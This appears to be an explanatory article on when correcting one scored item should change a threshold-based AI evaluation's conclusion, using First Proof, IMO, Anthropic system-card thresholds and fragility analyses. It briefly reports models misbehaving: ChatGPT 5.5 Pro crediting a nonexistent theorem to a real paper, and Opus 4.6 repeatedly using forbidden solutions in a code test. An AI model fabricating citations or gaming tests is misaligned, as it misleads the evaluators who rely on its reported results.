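# When a correction to one scored item should change the published conclusion of a threshold-based evaluation

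## What is a threshold-based evaluation, and how can one item be scored wrongly?

A threshold-based evaluation is a test in which an evaluator compares a score with a cutoff fixed beforehand and reports which side of it the score fell on. Driving theory tests and licensing examinations work this way, as do many tests that developers and outside evaluators use to find out whether an artificial intelligence model (a trained AI system) can do something well enough to matter. The published conclusion is often a few words, such as "passed" or "capability not ruled out". It depends on many individually marked answers, and markers make mistakes. When someone finds a mistake after publication, the evaluator has to decide whether to change only the score or the conclusion too.

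### From one answer to a published claim

A hypothetical test has 20 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and a pass mark of 14. Each question is an item, meaning a question, task or response that receives its own score. Each attempt a model makes at an item is a trial. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run several trials per item and combine the results.

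An item's score depends on the rule for combining its trials. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 75% of its trials at a task. Its chance of succeeding on all of three trials is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A model with the same ability can therefore pass or fail the item depending on whether the item requires one success or three, so nobody can say it was scored wrongly until the rule is written down.

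Suppose the invented test allows one trial per item and gives one point for each correct answer, and a model scores 16. The threshold is the pass mark, 14. The verdict is the result of comparing the score with the threshold, and here the model passes. A score of exactly 14 would also pass. Evaluators should decide in advance whether a score equal to the threshold passes, because "above 14" and "14 or above" give different verdicts for that score. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, here two items.

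The conclusion is what the report claims based on the verdict and any other evidence, for instance that the model can give a technician useful help. This claim goes well beyond the count. A textbook chapter titled *Validity* gives the example of a model that passed 430 of 500 questions. Interpreting this result as "strong reasoning ability" extends it to other question formats and to conditions of real use, neither of which the test sampled. A correction changes the score directly, but it affects the conclusion only to the extent that the conclusion depends on that score.

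Evaluators use such tests to rule a capability out or in. In a rule-out evaluation, they take a score below the threshold to show that the model lacks the capability. In a rule-in evaluation, they take a score above it as evidence that the model has the capability. The same 20 items could serve either purpose. A model might score 11 because it lacks the skill or because the testers prompted it badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of ten governmental members, warns that weak elicitation (the work of drawing out a model's best performance) can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. So a rule-out conclusion needs both a low score and some reason to think the testers tried hard. Marking a right answer wrong can lead evaluators to rule out a capability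 the model has, while marking a wrong answer right can lead them to rule in one it lacks.

A recheck of the model with 16 points finds two answers that the marker should have failed, and the score drops to 14. The model still passes, but with no margin, so one more mistake of the same kind would turn the pass into a fail. A laboratory manager who bought the model because it had passed with room to spare might want a second test before relying on it. The error was material because it could lead someone relying on the report to decide differently, even though the verdict is unchanged. An immaterial error changes a number but no decision that rests on it, as when a score of 20 becomes 19 and nobody needed more than a pass.

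A decisive correction goes further. After it, the published conclusion no longer follows by the report's own rule or reasoning. If the report said "passed", the step from 14 to 13 is decisive. If it said "passed with a clear margin", the drop from 16 to 14 already was. (The margin takes more work to calculate when items carry several trials or unequal weights.)

### How a marker gets an item wrong

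School and professional examiners have long listed these mistakes. Allalouf's 2007 teaching module, *Quality Control Procedures in the Scoring, Equating, and Reporting of Test Scores*, divides the path from answer sheet to score report into 11 steps and lists what can go wrong at each. The simplest mistake is a wrong answer key. If the right answer to item 7 is B but the key lists C, every candidate who chose B loses a point and every candidate who chose C gains one.

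Sometimes the question itself is faulty. It may have no correct answer, or two. A computing task may also leave out a detail that the automatic check depends on. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the check looks in only one place, so an agent can write a perfect script and fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails an item on every one of many trials, the item is more likely to be at fault than the model. A faulty question is also harder to fix than a wrong answer key. An evaluator can re-mark item 7 against the right answer, but if she removes a faulty question, she has a 19-item test, and it is no longer obvious that the pass mark should be 14.

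A grader can score an answer wrongly even when the question and the answer key are both sound. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) whose grading program marked "5 dollars" wrong because the correct answer was "$5". Graders that are language models can instead be too generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports on a system that attempted the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The team's automated graders gave its proofs roughly 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two proofs that each received one point from the official graders.

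A harder case is an answer that looks right but was reached by illegitimate means. One example comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set unpublished research problems to AI systems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a problem in metric geometry, quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, credited it to a real earlier paper that contains no such statement, and derived the result in a trivial step. The referees caught this and correctly rejected the proof, but a grader who checked the deduction and not the reference would have wrongly accepted it.

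A model can also produce a correct response by looking up the answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used First Proof's graded solutions to test automatic proof-checkers. The referee reports were online and amounted to an answer key, so the study blocked the First Proof website and GitHub and audited the sites that its agents visited. The response alone doesn't show whether the model looked up the answer, so the evaluator needs a record of how the model produced it.

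Finally, a sound judgement can be recorded wrongly. Allalouf mentions scanners that read an erased mark as an answer, and identity numbers entered one position off. *Viva La Vida* (2026) gives a modern example from its proof-search system, in which three language models reviewed each attempted proof. On one attempt, two of them rejected the proof, and the third never delivered a review because the call to its provider failed. The software stored that failure as "approved: false", the same way it stored a real rejection, so the record showed three votes against instead of two. The error was immaterial because the proof was wrong anyway.

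### Items with a line of their own

Most of these examples assume that an item has a right answer which a careful marker can identify. For proofs, essays and other long responses, someone often has to decide how good a response must be to count as correct. Each of those items then has its own threshold, in addition to the one for the whole evaluation.

For example, in First Proof's second batch, from June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 proofs. At least two expert referees read each proof, and an editorial board turned their recommendations into one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. Either of the top two ratings counted as a pass. When a proof had a mathematical gap, the organisers told referees to call the revisions minor rather than major if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could make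 the repair that nobody would need to check it. They also told referees that a comprehensible and correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

This rule is fairly sharp, but it still left room for argument. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that some answers were on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold", and therefore credited the best system with "six or seven" problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four to five. In the published decisions, the counts are six and five, respectively.

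A disagreement among referees can affect the score only if it crosses the boundary between minor revisions, which is a pass, and major revisions, which is a fail. On one proof about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra), the referees debated between "major revisions" and "reject". Both are fails, so the debate could not have changed the count.

A pass was a mistake under the rule as written if a new expert finds a counterexample to a lemma that the whole proof depends on, and no ready repair existed. The referees found such a counterexample in one system's answer to a probability problem. If the expert would only have rated a borderline proof one step lower, it seems wrong to call that a correction, because she has shown that the item was close, and the rule left close cases to the referees.

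Some researchers prefer not to force a verdict on such items. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, had at least three experts judge each problem from First Proof's first batch and labelled a solution "inconclusive" unless all of them agreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. Labelling solutions "inconclusive" leaves the total as a range. Discarding contested proofs gives a single total but removes the hardest judgements from the test.

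### Changes that resemble corrections

A correction changes a published score because someone scored an item wrongly under the rules in force at the time. Scores and verdicts also change for other reasons.

One is a fresh run. If the model in the invented test scores 16 on Monday and 14 on Thursday, both scores may be accurate. The gap can be large when the surrounding software changes too. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 Olympiad problems in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its task and manage its work. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its maker's harness and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The two scores fall on opposite sides of a medal boundary, though neither was misgraded.

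First Proof has a more borderline case. ProofCouncil, the harness built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, returned nothing on Problem 6 because of repeated server errors at OpenAI, whose model it used. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have earned "essentially flawless", but there is no proof to regrade, so only a new run could show whether it would have. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 did come from a separate retry. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which compares a newer system with these results, keeps ProofCouncil's blank in the denominator, so ProofCouncil's score stays at six out of ten rather than six out of nine.

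A changed scoring rule is easier to mistake for a correction, since the marks change while the responses stay the same. Referees agreed that one First Proof answer in topology fell short of publication standards, although its arguments were correct. It passed, as the rule required. A reader who thinks such a proof should fail disagrees with the rule but has not found a scoring error. Anthropic describes a similar case in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a customer-service test. The model failed the item as written, but served the customer better. Giving it the point would mean changing the success criterion and then rechecking every other model's answer to that item.

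First Proof changed its rules for the third batch, released in October 2026, so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately and could give a wrong proof a negative mark. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early answers, and asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

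The threshold can also change. If a regulator raises the pass mark from 14 to 17, a score of 16 becomes a fail even though the answers are the same.

### One correction, several conclusions

Reports usually publish more than one claim. First Proof's results supported a score for each system, a ranking, and a count of problems that at least one system had solved. The table counts the editorial decisions three ways: as published, after a hypothetical correction to one proof, and with the pass line raised to "essentially flawless". The hypothetical correction lowers ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3 from "minor revisions" to "major revisions", although all three of its referees recommended minor revisions.

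| | Passes as published | One proof regraded | Only flawless proofs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems with at least one pass | 7 | 6 | 3 |

First Proof set no pass mark for a whole system. Had it set one at five problems, ProofCouncil would pass before the regrade and after it, and for the conclusion "passed" the error would be immaterial to anyone who needed only that. For "ranked first" it would be decisive. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported ProofCouncil as the best performer, and a single changed rating would leave it in a three-way tie. (He also placed UCLA ahead of OpenAI. The pass counts give no ground for that order even as published.)

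Rankings are fragile in this way because they depend on the gap to the nearest rival, which can be one item even when the score is several items from the threshold. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest among its competitors to second place when researchers revised a flawed benchmark. That change came from revising the benchmark, not from regrading a single answer, but First Proof's leader was ahead by only one proof, so one changed grade could have created a tie for first place. The broader claim that public AI systems can solve some research-level problems rests on 17 passing proofs, and 16 would support it just as well.

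## How can one calculate whether a correction reverses the verdict?

To find out whether a correction reverses the verdict, the evaluator recalculates the score under the published rule and compares it with the threshold again. Anyone can do this by hand for First Proof, because each proof counts once and a regrade moves it from pass to fail. Many AI evaluations average several trials, give some items more weight than others, or report only the best attempt, so one scoring error can change the score by a whole item, by a fraction of one, or not at all.

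### Equal items with one trial each

Suppose a model gets k of n items right and passes if its score, k/n, is at least T. Someone then finds that one item was marked incorrectly. If the evaluator can establish the correct mark, she regrades the item, which raises the score to (k + 1)/n if the item should have been marked right and lowers it to (k − 1)/n if it should have been marked wrong.

If the item itself is faulty, the evaluator may remove it, and the size of the shift then depends on the original score, p = k/n. Removing an item that the model failed changes the score to k/(n − 1), an increase of p/(n − 1). Removing one that it passed changes the score to (k − 1)/(n − 1), a decrease of (1 − p)/(n − 1). For a model that gets half its items right, removing an item moves the score about half as far as regrading it. For a model at 90%, removing a failed item moves the score nearly as far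 as regrading it, while removing a passed item moves it about a tenth as far.

On the invented 20-item test with a pass mark of 14, a model that got 13 right fails by one item. Regrading one failed item raises its score to 14, a pass. If the pass mark is a percentage, 70%, removing that item instead gives 13/19, or 68.4%, which is still a fail. Removing a second failed item gives 13/18, or 72.2%, which is a pass. If the pass mark is a count of 14 correct answers, removing failed items can't change the verdict, because the model still has only 13. Evaluators should decide which kind of pass mark they mean before anyone finds a faulty item.

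The same formulas give the number of corrections needed to reverse a fail. With regrading, it is Tn − k, rounded up to a whole number. With removal of failed items, it is n − k/T, rounded up. If the score must be strictly above T and the formula already gives a whole number, one more correction is needed. For a pass, the evaluator counts downwards instead.

### Averages over several trials

When a model attempts each item several times, its score on an item can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a correction changes the model's total by the new item score minus the old one. If all ten of a model's attempts were correct, the correction adds 1 point if a faulty check rejected all of them and 0.3 if it rejected three.

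Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a result on SWE-bench Verified that is close enough to its threshold for a correction to matter. The benchmark is a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The model writes a fix for each bug, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Anthropic selected 45 tasks that would take a software engineer more than an hour and set the threshold at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model therefore had to solve more than 22.5 tasks on average. It solved 21.24, which is 1.26 below that threshold.

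Suppose a reviewer finds that the model failed some of these tasks on every trial because faulty tests made them impossible to pass. The table shows the score if she regrades those tasks as solved on every trial and if she removes them.

| Always-failed tasks corrected | Regraded as always solved | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.24 of 45 (47.2%) | 21.24 of 45 (47.2%) |
| 1 | 22.24 of 45 (49.4%) | 21.24 of 44 (48.3%) |
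| 2 | 23.24 of 45 (51.6%) | 21.24 of 43 (49.4%) |
| 3 | 24.24 of 45 (53.9%) | 21.24 of 42 (50.6%) |

It takes two faulty tasks to reverse the verdict if the reviewer regrades them as always solved, and three if she removes them. If she finds exactly two, the verdict depends on which she does. Regrading them as always solved is also the most generous assumption available. If sound tests accepted only half of the model's saved attempts at each task, the two corrections would add one point in total, and the score would reach only 22.24, which is too low to reverse the verdict.

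A reader can't take the calculation much further, because it is unclear how Anthropic arrived at 21.24. Ten runs that each solve a whole number of tasks have an average with at most one decimal place. Elsewhere in the document Anthropic mentions 30 trials for every evaluation in this group, but 30 runs would give 21.23 or 21.27. Twenty-five runs would give exactly 21.24, and 29 would give it after rounding, so perhaps some trials dropped out. The number matters to anyone correcting a single trial. With ten trials per task, 13 attempts wrongly marked as failures would be enough to reverse the verdict, and with 25 trials it would take 32. (Whether a fresh set of trials would land on the same side of the line is a separate question, about sampling error.)

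### Items with different weights

Let each item have a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and let S be the weighted average of the item scores. Regrading an item from s to s′ changes S by w(s′ − s). Removing the item and scaling up the remaining weights changes S by w(S − s)/(1 − w). Removal therefore raises S if the item scored below S and lowers it if the item scored above.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on a weighted suite of machine-learning research tasks with a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic had set the threshold low enough to be confident that a model scoring below it could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A score above it called for closer scrutiny. Only a correction that lowers the score could reverse this verdict. The margin is 0.0124, so the score on a task with 5% of the weight would have to fall by about 0.25. Removing a task with the same weight and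 a score of 0.9 would also reverse the verdict, because the suite score would drop to 0.597. Regrading a task with less than 1.24% of the weight could not reverse it, even if the task's score fell from 1 to 0.

Anthropic says it weighted the tasks by their quality and by how well they covered important research skills, but it doesn't list the weights, so a reader can't tell which tasks are weighted heavily enough for a correction to reverse the verdict. All the tasks allow partial credit, and a loss of 0.25 on one of them could come from an ordinary disagreement over how much credit half-finished work deserves. The previous model, Opus 4.5, scored 0.604, so a loss of just over 0.08 on the same 5% task would have taken it below the threshold.

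### Best attempts and "at least once"

Some evaluations keep only the highest score from several trials. Raising one trial's score then changes the result only if the new score exceeds the current highest. Lowering a score changes the result only if it was the highest, and the result can't fall below the second-highest score.

On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4.6's best score in five trials was 0.79. Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as ruling the capability out and a score above 0.8 as ruling it in for ASL-3, one of the company's levels of safeguards. Scores in between call for more evaluation. Anthropic described 0.79 as "at" the threshold, though the written rule puts it in the middle zone. A correction would move the result above the threshold if it added slightly more than 0.01 to the best trial or raised any of the other four above 0.8. A best-of-five result is more exposed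 to generous marking than to strict marking, because one overly generous mark can become the score, while another trial may well set the score if one is marked too strictly.

A verdict is most vulnerable to a correction when only one trial succeeded. In a forecasting test, the model had to match an expert's prediction error of 5.8 or get below it. Opus 4.6 met that threshold on the medium variant in only one trial, with an error of 5.76. The gap is 0.04 in units of error, or about 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale that Anthropic also uses for this test. Neither number helps much in judging how secure the verdict is, because the verdict would reverse if a reviewer found that this one run had broken the task's rules, however many other runs there were.

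Anthropic's own review found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of another test, on speeding up low-level code. The company argued that the scoring problems it had found did not affect its overall picture of the model, partly because it ran 30 trials and mostly reported the maximum. It also noted that these tests did not decide its rule-out. The argument about maximums works when a good attempt is wrongly failed, since another of the 30 will probably make up for it, but it is much weaker when an invalid attempt is wrongly credited, because that attempt may be the maximum.

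If a model succeeded c times, it takes c downward corrections to overturn the claim that "the model did this at least once". One upward correction overturns the claim that it never did. The hypothetical regrade of ProofCouncil's Problem 3 would lower First Proof's count of solved problems by one, because no other system had passed that problem.

### Rules that combine several tests

If a model must cross the threshold on every test in a group, a downward correction to any one score can reverse the combined verdict, so the test with the smallest margin matters most. If crossing on one test is enough, the verdict reverses only when every test that crossed has fallen back below its threshold. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to cross the lower thresholds on all six of a set of short computational biology tasks, and Anthropic counted this as passing the rule-out threshold for the whole set.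 A correction that put one task back below its threshold would leave five out of six, the kind of result that had not been enough to pass the threshold for the set.

Combined rules can also be ambiguous in ways that nobody notices until there is a correction. Another of Anthropic's evaluations tests whether a model's DNA designs would get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. A model reaches the low-concern threshold if it succeeds "for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method". This could mean that a single method must miss all ten pathogens, or that each pathogen must be missed by some method, possibly a different one each time. If a model had beaten one method on all ten pathogens and a second method on most of them, and a reviewer struck out one success against the first method, the model would probably no longer meet the threshold under the single-method reading.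 Under the other reading, it would still meet the threshold if the second method had also missed that pathogen. No model in Anthropic's results came close enough to the threshold for the difference to matter.

### When the margin is zero

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, the gold medal cutoff was 35 points, according to the IMO's *Results* table and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its system had solved five problems perfectly, scoring exactly 35 points, and that the olympiad's coordinators had marked its solutions. OpenAI also reported 35 points, but NDTV (2025) quoted one of its researchers as saying that three former medallists had graded the proofs.

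Both scores count as gold because a score equal to the cutoff passes, but losing one point would put either below it. Thang Luong, who led the Google DeepMind team, said the same of OpenAI's claim in a post quoted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that only the organisers had the official marking guideline, and added, "With one point deducted, it is a Silver, not Gold." His words read more naturally as a warning that losing a point would change the medal, though Maginative took him to mean that OpenAI's model had lost one.

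Scores exactly at a medal cutoff were common in 2025. Four of the six British contestants had one, three with 35 points, the cutoff for gold, and one with 28, the cutoff for silver. A complete solution earns seven points, so totals tend to cluster at multiples of seven, and both cutoffs were multiples of seven. Evaluators whose tests have a few large items can expect similar clustering, and could choose a threshold between the likely totals.

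In July 2026 the Chinese companies RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*) and Huawei (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*) each reported the maximum of 42 points. The gold cutoff that year was 29 (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ*), so each company had 13 points to spare for the claim "gold-medal level". If a marker cancelled one whole problem, the score would fall to 35, which is still gold. Cancelling a second would lower it to 28, below the cutoff. For the claim "full marks", the margin was zero, as it is for any perfect score.

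In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the automated score was about three points above the gold cutoff, but the official score was one point above it.

### The fragility index

Clinical researchers can measure this kind of closeness with the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change before a statistically significant trial result stopped being significant. A result conventionally counts as significant if its P-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing, is below 0.05. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed the index in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. To calculate it, they took the group with fewer events (heart attacks, say), changed one patient from "no event" to "event", recalculated the P-value, and repeated this until it reached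 0.05.

They illustrated the idea with two invented trials. In the first, one of 100 treated patients has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on placebo, and P is 0.02. One more heart attack among the treated patients raises P to 0.06, so the index is 1. In the second, 200 of 4,000 treated patients have heart attacks, against 250 of 4,000 on placebo. P is again 0.02, but one more heart attack among the treated patients makes no visible difference to P.

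When Walsh and colleagues applied the index to 399 significant results from five leading medical journals, the median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. One trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks had 2,316 patients and an index of 1. A later trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 4 across 47 trials.

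A low index doesn't show that a result is wrong. The index overlaps with the P-value. In Walsh and colleagues' data, the median index was 3 for trials with P between 0.01 and 0.05, and 26 for those below 0.001. A trial that barely reaches significance will usually have a low index, so reporting both numbers partly counts the same weakness twice. *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024) called for better interpretation of the index.

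Walsh and colleagues' comparison of the fragility index with missing data is more useful for evaluators. Of the 306 trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, 162 had lost more patients than their fragility index. In those trials, the unknown outcomes could, in principle, have made the result non-significant. This is a worst case, because enough of the missing patients would have to have been in the group with fewer events and to have had the event. When the researchers counted only losses from that group, the number of trials fell to 132.

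An evaluator can likewise compare the number of regrades that would reverse a verdict with the number of items whose marks are in doubt. For Opus 4.6's 45 coding tasks, two regrades would reverse the verdict if the model always failed both tasks. If a reviewer doubts the tests for only one task, she can leave the question open, because regrading that task would not lift the model over the threshold. If she doubts the tests for five, the verdict may depend on what she finds when she checks them.

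### Searching for the few data points that matter

Counting is harder when the result comes from a statistical model, because data points then affect the result by different amounts. An analyst could delete every small group of points and rerun the analysis each time, but with 400 data points there are about a billion ways to delete four. At one second per analysis, that would take more than 33 years.

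*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) describes a quick way to estimate how deleting data points would change a result. The method gives every point a weight of 1, calculates how quickly the result would change if that weight fell slightly, and uses this rate to estimate the effect of deleting the point. The analyst ranks the points by their estimated effect in the direction of interest, adds up the largest effects until the total would reverse the result, and then reruns the analysis once without those points.

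For a plain percentage score, the method closely approximates the removal formula. Deleting one failed item out of n raises a score p by exactly p/(n − 1), and the method estimates the increase as p/n. For the 45 coding tasks, the estimated score after three removals is 50.3%, and the true score is 50.6%. By either figure, the third removal reverses the verdict. The estimate becomes less accurate as the share of deleted data grows.

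Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known economic studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single observation out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, removing less than 1% of a sample of 23,741 could turn most of the health results into significant results of the opposite sign. Other findings held even with 5% or 10% of the data removed. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because the sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation in the data, and that ratio need not improve as the sample grows. The researchers suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

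*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ, sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)), and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. A loss to a much weaker opponent is very unlikely under this formula, so it lowers a strong model's estimated strength more than a loss to a close rival does.

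Deleting two of 57,477 votes made the top two models swap places. In each of those votes, one of the top two had lost to a much lower-ranked model, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, the top two swapped only after Huang and colleagues deleted 92 of 3,355 votes. They suspect that the better questions and judges explain the difference, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. They confirmed each swap by refitting the ranking without the deleted votes. However, when their method finds no small group of votes that changes a ranking, one may still exist.

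Deleting a vote in this way tests the ranking without correcting anything. Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 examine the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, and it judged both unlike what a typical user would prefer. But the users who cast them may have preferred the weaker model's answer, in which case nobody had made a scoring error.

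## Should the conclusion change if the score crosses the line but the evidence has barely moved?

A correction that moves a score across the threshold always reverses the verdict, but whether the conclusion should also change depends on what kind of conclusion it is. Some conclusions are rulings on which side of the threshold the score fell, such as "the score was below the threshold" or "the candidate failed", and these must change when the score crosses. Others are inferences from the score about something nobody can observe directly, such as "the model lacks the ability". For these, a score just above the threshold is almost the same evidence as a score just below it.

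In James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* (2011), a short exchange about pass marks, Gregory Stone argues that setting a pass mark is an evaluative decision about what a person must have mastered, so a fail doesn't become "false" because someone would have put the mark elsewhere. But he also objects to employers and schools that treat a single score as equivalent to competence, which takes far more than one test to establish.

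AI developers publish both kinds of conclusion, sometimes about the same result. When Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research autonomously, it found that the model had "roughly reached" the thresholds for using benchmark results alone to rule out ASL-4, a higher level of safeguards. It therefore ruled out ASL-4 based mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its staff. One of the benchmark results was the score of 21.24 out of 45 coding tasks, against a threshold of 22.5. If two regrades took that score over the threshold, the statement "it scored below the threshold" would be false, but the survey answers would not change.

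### How far two corrections move the evidence

Suppose we infer that the model would solve fewer than half of all coding tasks like these 45. The model's true pass rate is its average on a very large number of such tasks. The 45 tasks are a sample, and a different sample might have been easier or harder. The standard error measures how much a score typically differs from the true pass rate because of which tasks were sampled.

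*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the usual standard error of a pass rate p on n items scored right or wrong, √(p(1 − p)/n). Counted in items, this is √(np(1 − p)), or 3.35 tasks for 45 tasks and a pass rate of 47.2%. Scores averaged over several trials can fall between 0 and 1, so they vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same mean, and the standard error is at most 3.35 tasks. The score is 1.26 tasks below the threshold, or about 0.38 standard errors.

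To turn this into a probability, the evaluator needs a prior, a view of which pass rates were plausible before the test. A flat prior treats every pass rate as equally likely. With a flat prior and a normal (bell-shaped) approximation, the probability that the true pass rate is above half is the area of the bell curve more than 0.38 standard errors above its centre, which is about 35%. The table repeats the calculation with one task regraded as always solved, and then with two.

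| Tasks corrected | Score out of 45 | Verdict | Probability that the true pass rate is above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.24 | Below | 35% |
| 1 | 22.24 | Below | 47% |
| 2 | 23.24 | Above | 59% |

Each correction raises the probability by about 12 percentage points. Only the second reverses the verdict, although both add the same amount of evidence. Even after both, the evaluator knows little about which side of the line the true pass rate is on.

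Bowyer and colleagues argue mainly that the normal approximation makes error bars too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a more reliable formula for proportions, or a Beta distribution, which gives the exact answer for a flat prior when items are scored right or wrong. For the 45 coding tasks, the choice of method hardly matters because the score is near the middle of the scale. The Beta distribution gives the same three probabilities to within about a percentage point. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 33% to 61% before the corrections and from 37% to 66% after both.

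The choice matters much more near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 items on a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 10%. Under the Beta distribution, the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold is 11%. If a reviewer then finds that one of the 20 answers was right, the score rises to 5%, which is still below the threshold, so the ruling doesn't change. But the probability that the true rate is above the threshold rises to 36%, which makes the evidence for the ruling considerably weaker.

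### These tasks, or tasks like these?

These calculations treat the 45 tasks as a random sample, but Anthropic selected only long ones. Someone could also ask only how well the model performs on those 45 tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model performs on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would perform on the wider population of similar items. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the interval also has to account for which items the test happened to include. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

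For benchmark accuracy, the only remaining chance variation is between trials. With ten trials per task, the standard error for the coding test is at most about 1.06 tasks, less than a third of the earlier figure. The probability that the model would solve more than half of these particular tasks in the long run is at most 12% before any correction, at most 40% after one, and at least 76% after two. The same two regrades therefore seriously weaken the claim "the model solves fewer than half of these tasks", but have much less effect on the claim "the model solves fewer than half of tasks like these". A claim about ability needs the second, but evaluators often don't make clear which they mean.

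Recent guidance would at least give readers the numbers to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires at minimum a confidence interval or standard error with each summary score. Full credit also requires the number of runs, which readers can't establish for the 21.24 figure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that existing recommendations mostly assume large benchmarks and offer no guidance on small samples or scores from language-model judges. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide, NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Even with a confidence interval, an evaluator must still decide which conclusion to publish when the interval includes the threshold.

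### A known mistake is not noise

A score should be corrected even if the correction is smaller than the standard error, as it is here, where one task is less than a third of 3.35 tasks. The standard error describes chance variation in an unknown direction, but the evaluator knows which way a faulty answer key moved the score. The Virginia Department of Education's *Standard Error of Measurement*, a page explaining the state's school tests, describes such chance error as "unrelated to the accuracy of scoring".

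OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for laboratories that test things against legal limits, assumes that they have corrected every significant systematic error they recognise before they compare a result with a limit. The evaluator should likewise correct the score first and then work out how uncertain the corrected score is.

This is more pressing when the judge is a language model. If the judge is slightly too generous on every item, the score will be too high, and a confidence interval calculated from the judge's marks will be centred on the wrong value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the choices it considers, and describes ways to correct the bias by combining human and AI marks.

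### What a wrong decision would cost

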